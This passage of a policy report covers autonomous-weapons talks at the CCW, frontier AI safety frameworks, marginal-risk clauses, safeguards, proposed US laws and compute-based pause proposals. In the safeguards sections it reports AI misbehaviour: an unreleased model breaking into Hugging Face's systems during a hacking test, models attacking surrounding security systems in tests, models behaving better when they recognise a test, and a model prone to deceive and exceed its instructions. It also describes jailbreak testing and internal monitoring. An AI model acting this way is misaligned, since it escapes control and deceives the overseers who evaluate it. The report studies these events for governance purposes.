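At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It regards human control as important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia is right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, since the ban on indiscriminate attacks covers every weapon. But existing law does not specify how long such a weapon may search for targets or how well a commander must understand its software, and Russia's approach would leave both questions to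 the army that uses it.

*China.* China welcomed the expert group's report and supports developing rules within the CCW, by consensus. In a 2022 paper it proposed its own two-tier approach, with a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The characteristics it listed included being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to go beyond what humans expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so if the ban applied only to weapons with all of the listed characteristics, China could support it and still keep nearly every autonomous weapon it is likely to build.

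### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh met in Geneva in November 2026, the year UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. The seven states proposed negotiations on binding rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR.

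Delegates reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday, 21 November. Jurist reports that the final document, which they approved in draft, gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and governments will decide only when the drafting is complete. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, says the group must also work by consensus. If the group keeps to its past schedule of ten days a year, it will have 20 days of formal meetings.

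Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument instead of its elements. But states that oppose a treaty gave up very little, because they can still insist on a non-binding text in 2028.

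The conference also showed how far the consensus rule can separate a decision from majority opinion. Several counts of that majority are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 163 states | Voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament |
| 130 countries | Had expressed support for a binding agreement by August 2026 |
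| 98 states | Supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one at the conference |
| 66 CCW parties | Had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text |

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots compiled the last three. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than Jurist's description of the category, which includes states that are merely open to negotiating. The 163 votes are even weaker evidence of support for a ban. A 2025 draft resolution in the same committee, published by the United Nations, asked CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and a government can vote for wording like that without promising to support a ban. Even so, 98 is far more than half of the CCW's 128 parties.

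### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

After the conference, Max Tegmark, chair of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he argued that the talks would drag on while the weapons killed civilians. Supporters of the landmine ban had left the CCW in similar frustration, and its last attempt to regulate a weapon, the cluster munitions protocol, failed in 2011.

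The urgency of regulation depends partly on how widely armies already use autonomous weapons, and reports differ. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. Activists cited by ABC News say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control. It also cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. That figure reflects how deadly drones have become rather than harm from autonomy, and a treaty that required human control could leave most of those attacks untouched.

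The evidence still supports acting soon. An army that already has armed drones with cameras can make many of them more autonomous by changing their software, so autonomous weapons could spread much faster than weapons that needed new factories. Armies that come to depend on autonomy will find it harder to give up. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build such weapons. Their access makes delay more dangerous, but it also limits what a treaty between states can achieve.

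Parties to the CCW can begin negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN has to convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65, and 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, so they could probably start talks whenever they chose. Finishing the talks would be harder, because Article 8 also provides that states adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus. Russia or the United States could therefore claim a veto over the result.

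A separate treaty would avoid that veto, but several of the leading military powers would probably not join. Even without such powers, the landmine and cluster munition bans changed what their members did, largely by making them destroy their stocks. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have less to destroy, since they could keep their drones and remove or disable the banned function. Compliance would also be harder to check. The wreckage of a drone can show who made it, but seldom whether a person or the software chose the target, and the army that launched it holds the records. Political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer have argued for similar reasons that the landmine campaign is a poor model for a campaign against autonomous weapons.

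Limits on time, area and targets reduce harm only if the armies that have the weapons follow them, so the CCW is a useful place to negotiate them because Russia, the United States and China are all members. These limits also preserve most of the weapons' military value, so a consensus text might include some of them, though perhaps only as guidelines. A ban on targeting people would remove an option that major armies want to keep, so it has little chance of being adopted in the CCW. States that want this ban will probably have to negotiate it elsewhere.

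The willing states could negotiate a separate treaty and keep talking in the CCW. Talks on cluster munitions continued there for more than three years after other states had adopted a ban in Dublin, and nothing in the new mandate prevents a similar arrangement. The main risk is that the major powers would use a separate treaty as an excuse to stop negotiating in the CCW, but they have offered so little there that the willing states would not lose much. Waiting until 2028 would give armies two more years to build autonomy into their weapons and plans.

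## Allowing frontier AI under safeguards

Developers release most frontier models under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities their models reach. The developer tests a model for these capabilities, compares the results with a threshold, adds safeguards, and then decides whether to release the model widely, to a few users or not at all. This is harm reduction because development continues as long as the developer thinks it has made the danger small enough.

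### From a test to a release

OpenAI's Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It is concerned with severe harm, which means killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each capability has two thresholds:

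- *High* means that the model significantly increases an existing risk. A model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended computers would qualify.
- *Critical* means that the model creates a new kind of threat. One way to qualify is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

The tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could do with the model, so OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious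 flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

OpenAI then had to guard against malicious users and against the model itself. To stop malicious users, it combined refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. On the company's jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one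 success (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers should catch many that the model answers, so the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how safe the whole system is.

The danger from the model itself had a recent precedent. During a hacking test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but some models can recognise a test and may behave better in it than they would in use. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists this among the main obstacles to safety testing.

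The Hugging Face break-in also happened before there was any release to decide on. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it, but its research systems had weaker ones. The company has since extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

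At the end of the process, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI chose a general release for Astra, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Later in September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson approves of the decision but does not think a private company should make it.

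Much of the process depends on OpenAI's judgement. The company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, found that the framework requests actions but makes none unavoidable. That would be true of almost any voluntary policy. Their more useful finding is that the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group. The staff who do the testing also depend on the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

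### What happened to the promises to stop

A safety framework comes closest to prohibition when the developer promises to stop if its safeguards are not ready. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened such promises.

| Developer | Earlier promise | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause development and release if safeguards for the next capability level are not ready (2023) | Dropped in February 2026; delay now promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
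| OpenAI | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Changed in April 2025; High models allowed with safeguards |
| OpenAI | Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards (2025) | Partly followed with Astra; rewrite announced in August 2026 |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original promise, which applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research, in two situations:

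- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- *All its close competitors are careful.* If they can make a strong case for the safety of their own models, Anthropic will wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This may usually be the case, because Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it has gone beyond its written policy. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for hacking, but Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It also postponed a training run in November.

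OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical faced its first test on 7 August, when the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but continued some Astra training under stricter security. OpenAI can argue that it complied, because it had new safeguards in place by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical. But it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still working on the new version eleven days after the 7 August announcement.

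Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a written argument that the model is safe before releasing it. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore leave themselves room to adopt weaker safeguards if their competitors do.

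### Marginal risk and the rival-release clause

The reasoning for this relies on marginal risk, as did Anthropic's objection to the US government's June order. If criminals can already use a rival's equally good hacking model, blocking every hacking request on Astra would prevent few attacks but would still inconvenience people who repair software.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework makes this a rule. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the rule could apply even to a model OpenAI rated Critical.

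Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell equally capable models and each receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month. Alder's safeguards let 1% of them through and Birch's let through 3%. Safeguards annoy paying customers, so both companies would like to loosen them. A clause like OpenAI's allows Alder to loosen its safeguards as long as they remain stricter than Birch's. Birch's policy allows a small addition to existing risk, which Birch interprets as letting through up to two percentage points more of these requests than Alder does.

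| Move | Alder lets through | Birch lets through | Dangerous requests answered each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 3% | 400 |
| Alder loosens | 2% | 3% | 500 |
| Birch loosens | 2% | 4% | 600 |
| Alder loosens | 3% | 4% | 700 |
| Birch loosens | 3% | 5% | 800 |

The harm has doubled after four moves, and neither company has broken its policy. If Birch had OpenAI's clause too, it could not loosen its safeguards, because they are already weaker than Alder's. The decline would stop when Alder's safeguards were only slightly better than Birch's. But in practice, the companies would use different tests, and each could sincerely believe its own safeguards were stricter.

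OpenAI's condition about overall risk could also stop the decline, but only if the company compares the new level of risk with the original one. Going from 400 answered requests to 800 is a meaningful increase, while going from 700 to 800 is easier to excuse, and the framework does not specify which starting point to use. The framework also lets competitors influence the decision less visibly, because the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the requirement to announce a change does not apply to those judgments.

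Anthropic has given the fullest reply to this worry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Because society faces the total risk from all developers, a promise made without regard to competitors could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it. If it relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its own rules require it to publish an analysis of its competitors, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

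The reply is convincing when the rival's model is equally capable, easy to get and impossible to withdraw. It is much less convincing when the rival could still improve its safeguards, because a developer that loosens its own removes some of the pressure on the rival to do so. A second model can also add to the harm by being cheaper or easier to use, even if it can do nothing new. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model's own safeguards were good enough, not by using the clause.

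### Removing dangerous knowledge

The most direct safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about biological threats out of the training text for several small models, then tried to retrain the models on such material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier methods applied after training could withstand. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

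Bengio and colleagues consider filtering training data the hardest safeguard to undo after a model is released. Removing knowledge from a finished model is less reliable, and they list it as an open research problem partly because an attacker may be able to train the knowledge back in.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Few users need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a general-purpose model can do without that knowledge. But a model can't write good software or repair flaws without understanding how software fails, so Astra's hacking skills would be hard to filter out without making it a worse programmer. Even in biology, a model with strong general scientific ability might work out some of the missing knowledge. The experiment could not test this because it used small models.

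### Limiting access to vetted users

Developers can keep a dangerous skill in the model and choose who may use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this with Mythos Preview. OpenAI is giving a few testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions and plans to include more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expects its safeguards to block some legitimate work by other users, including work unrelated to security.

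Vetting works well for hacking capabilities because many of the people with the best reasons to use them are easy to identify. A bank or a browser maker can prove who it is and what it wants to protect. But small organisations and independent researchers may wait longer for access, even though they often maintain important software. Trusted accounts are also attractive targets for theft, especially if their holders can switch off protections that apply to everyone else.

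The number of flaws that Glasswing's partners found shows that defenders used the model, but it is also an incomplete measure of success, because the public is safer only once somebody fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Maintainers of that software who were only just keeping up before would need more than eleven times their old capacity to keep up now.

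### Strengthening defences outside the model

Some safeguards work no matter which model an attacker uses, such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a terrorist cannot buy the parts of a virus. The *Singapore Consensus* made this kind of resilience a separate area of research in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

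Recent evidence from cyber defence supports this. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

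Attackers already bypass access controls by using resold accounts, and they can sometimes avoid the controls entirely by using open models. Ordinary security work, such as installing updates and limiting what each user account can access, is therefore one of the most useful responses to AI misuse. It also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so it is worth paying for even if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

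The agency's finding may not hold for the strongest models. Installing updates stops attacks on known flaws, but a Critical model can find flaws for which no update exists. The agency also could assess only the attacks it knew about, and the most skilful attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed. Many hospitals and small firms have never managed to follow good security practice, and faster attacks leave them less time to catch up. Defending against biological weapons is harder still, because nobody can update people's immune systems within days.

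### When the weights are open

Releasing a model's weights removes most of these safeguards, because the developer can no longer vet users, monitor requests or suspend accounts. Filtered training data and defences outside the model still give some protection.

Open-weight models therefore need a stricter test before release. The developer has to assess what the model could do after a skilled person had tried to remove every protection, whereas it can judge the safety of a closed model as part of a whole system that includes classifiers. OpenAI's framework treats the release of weights as a new deployment that may need new reports, and it calls for tests that retrain the model as an attacker would.

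Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed ones matter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that holds for hacking, an open model as good as Astra would arrive between December 2026 and September 2027. Restricting Astra would still be worthwhile, because defenders could use the time to find and repair flaws, but it would not keep the capability from criminals for long.

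An open release also permanently changes the marginal-risk calculation for everyone else. If Birch in the earlier example sold access through its own servers, it could later tighten its safeguards, and Alder would have to follow. But once Birch published the weights, Alder could cite them indefinitely to argue that its own model adds little risk.

### What the law adds

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked US Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups argued that companies' transparency commitments are "ultimately only voluntary" and that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep them. These groups campaign for regulation, but the changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises support their point that a company can rewrite a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient.

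California's Senate Bill 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the law does not set a required level of safety, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic now describes many of its plans as public goals and "not hard commitments".

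The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and its list of risks differs from the companies' own. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but regulation led it to bring back a similar category. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to show how OpenAI meets the European and Californian rules, includes a section on harmful manipulation.

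Congress has not passed a comparable law. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

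### When a government could block a model

The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe.

| Law or proposal | Who checks the model | When the government could block it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | Never; the state can only seek penalties |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer; the European Commission can also evaluate it | The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model where necessary |
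| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Independent organisations | If the regulator considers it dangerous, though there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | If the Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous |
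| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Evaluators who certify themselves | Only if a federal court agrees |

Under SB 53, OpenAI could release Astra as soon as it had published the required documents. It could also release the model in Europe without prior approval, but the Commission could intervene afterwards and fine OpenAI if it didn't comply. The MONITOR Act would keep Astra off the market until the regulator approved it, even if the regulator was only slow or unsure. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Even without a new law, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

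The SAFE AI Act would require tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it sells one. The internal requirement is important because a rule about public release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, so a law that mostly permits development could still contain a prohibition.

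Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws while giving the department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

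The case for involving a court is reasonable. In June the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models with a letter that did not specify the security concern, and a judge could have demanded an explanation. But a law could give companies a quick appeal without making the government win a case before it can stop a release. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

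Timing may matter as much as the legal test. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. If open models stay 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, anyone could by then download models as capable as the best closed models of mid-2027, and an order to the closed models' developers would no longer keep those capabilities from the public.

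## Prohibiting or delaying frontier AI

Safety frameworks and most AI laws let developers keep building more capable models as long as they manage the risks. Proposals to prohibit or delay frontier AI would stop part of that work, such as training models above a certain size or using them to build their successors. No government has enacted a general ban of this kind, but Anthropic postponed one of its own training runs in November 2026, a small real case to compare with the proposals.

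### What the proposals would forbid

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major lab paused.

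Later campaigns chose different targets. In September 2025 the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, the campaign's workshops had converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control over AI, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign left the exact limits to negotiators. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

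The Statement on Superintelligence, also from the Future of Life Institute, followed in October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The signatories want a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The coalition would monitor runs down to 10<sup>22</sup> and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025)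 summarises an earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would use licensing and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time, though signatories wanted safety rules by then |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Developing superintelligence | 20 years | The passing of time |
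| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Capabilities and uses for governments to agree on | No end date | Nothing specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Open-ended | A judgement that development can go ahead without the main risks |

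The Statement calls for a "prohibition", but a ban that ends when two conditions are met is a moratorium. A moratorium with a fixed end date may expire before anyone has solved the safety problem. One that ends when conditions are met avoids that, but somebody has to decide when they are met, and the Statement does not name anyone. If opponents of AI could always deny that a consensus existed, the moratorium would in effect be permanent.

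Many people in the AI industry want governments to be able to slow AI down, but are not yet asking them to do it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It explains that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world currently has no way to slow everyone down together.

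### Prohibitions already in law

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and concluded that most existing national rules could not be used to build an international agreement on red lines, partly because the rules mostly target uses of AI while the debate on red lines is mainly about capabilities. The six areas of the Global Call cover only 43% of the prohibitions. Rules that address the same danger also approach it differently. To prevent loss of control, for instance, Emirati ethics texts forbid AI from hurting or deceiving people on its own initiative, New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a kill switch, and India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

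Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify how a breach would be detected. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor.

The largest group of binding bans is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It forbids, for example, selling or using an AI system that builds a face-recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Regulators do not need to show that the database harmed anyone or measure how capable the system is, because collecting the photographs is itself the offence. A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

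Britain has also started to ban tools. As introduced, the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. The offence may not yet be in force, because British offences often take effect only when ministers set a date. Related offences cover "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. The word "purported" suggests that the law covers a tool sold for this purpose, whether or not it works well.

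A ban that defines a tool by its purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, needs no capability test. This approach suits products with almost no lawful use. It is much harder to apply to a frontier model, because the developer builds it for thousands of purposes and it may acquire a dangerous skill that nobody intended.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on frontier AI therefore needs some other definition, and each of the main candidates has a serious problem.

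A ban on AI that causes a catastrophe acts too late, because a court can punish the developer only after people have died or a power grid has failed. The threat of punishment may make developers more careful, but it is a weak deterrent if they don't expect the disaster, or if the disaster would leave nobody able to punish them.

A ban defined by capability can take effect earlier, but the regulator usually needs a trained model to test. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating for hacking only after building it, and had to keep it secure from then on. Tests can also understate what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. "More powerful than GPT-4" described only a handful of systems in 2023, but within two years it included downloadable models.

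Computing power is the only one of these measures that a regulator can check before training starts. Barnett and colleagues think governments are technically ready to define computing thresholds, but that defining capability thresholds still needs significant work. The drawback of computing thresholds is that developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation.

To see who a computing limit would catch, suppose a government banned training above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text (a word or piece of a word). If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The last row of the table is a hypothetical model, and the others use figures that the developers published.

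| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Caught by a ban at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | None of the three limits |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> |
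| Invented model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> |

A ban at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would stop the invented model and allow the other three. Schwab and colleagues note that the largest models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also fall below this limit on published estimates, so both companies could continue. Lowering the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's figure, would stop Llama but still allow DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama, used less than a tenth of the computation, and beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

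The limit would also soon miss models as capable as the hypothetical one. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the low end of current estimates, a developer could match that model a year later with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> leaves more room for such progress, but it would also stop many models that nobody considers catastrophic.

A threshold is less likely to become outdated if regulators can change it. The EU and South Korea already use fixed criteria but also let authorities designate other models as covered by their rules. Under a ban, this power would let a regulator cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. It would also give officials wide discretion, as the June order against Anthropic did. Regulators could then use a limit on computation to decide which models to inspect more closely, and base the ban itself on tests and expert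 judgement.

### Enforcing a halt through chips

Barnett and colleagues, who work at MIRI, divide the activities a government might need to restrict into three:

- *Training* creates a new model.
- *Post-training* changes an existing model, for example by teaching it to use tools or removing its refusals.
- *Inference* means running a model. A government may need to restrict it if a dangerous model already exists, or if thousands of copies could do AI research without people.

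Chip controls work best for restricting training. MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip of 2023). One H100 can theoretically perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in practice. The table shows estimates of what someone could do with an unmonitored cluster of 16.

| Activity | Operations | Time on 16 chips |
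|---|---|---|
| Train a model up to the draft's limit | 10<sup>24</sup> | About 5 years |
| Post-train a model up to the draft's separate limit | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 6 months |
| Make a smaller change to an existing model | 10<sup>21</sup> | Less than 2 days |
| Run a large open-weight model | Depends on use | Can start at once |

A rule that makes secret training impractically slow would still let small groups run a top open-weight model and make limited changes to it, because sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold one. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer machines from monitoring, but they accept that this may be impossible if dangerous models have spread or need very little computing power.

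To restrict large training runs, governments would have to know where AI chips are. They could track shipments from manufacturers, gather the chips in registered data centres and send inspectors to count them. Missing chips are dangerous mainly if somebody can combine them. If 50 hidden clusters of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five weeks. Training across distant clusters does lose some speed, but it is becoming more efficient.

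Even after inspectors find the chips, they need to know how they are being used, because a data centre could legally run models for customers while secretly training a new one. Inspectors could look for signs of training from outside, or limit the connections between chips to make large training runs impractical. They could also require hardware that reports or restricts its own use. The table below shows how ready Barnett and colleagues considered some of these methods in 2025.

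| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| No technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; monitoring or restricting whole data centres; confirming that a chip factory has shut down |
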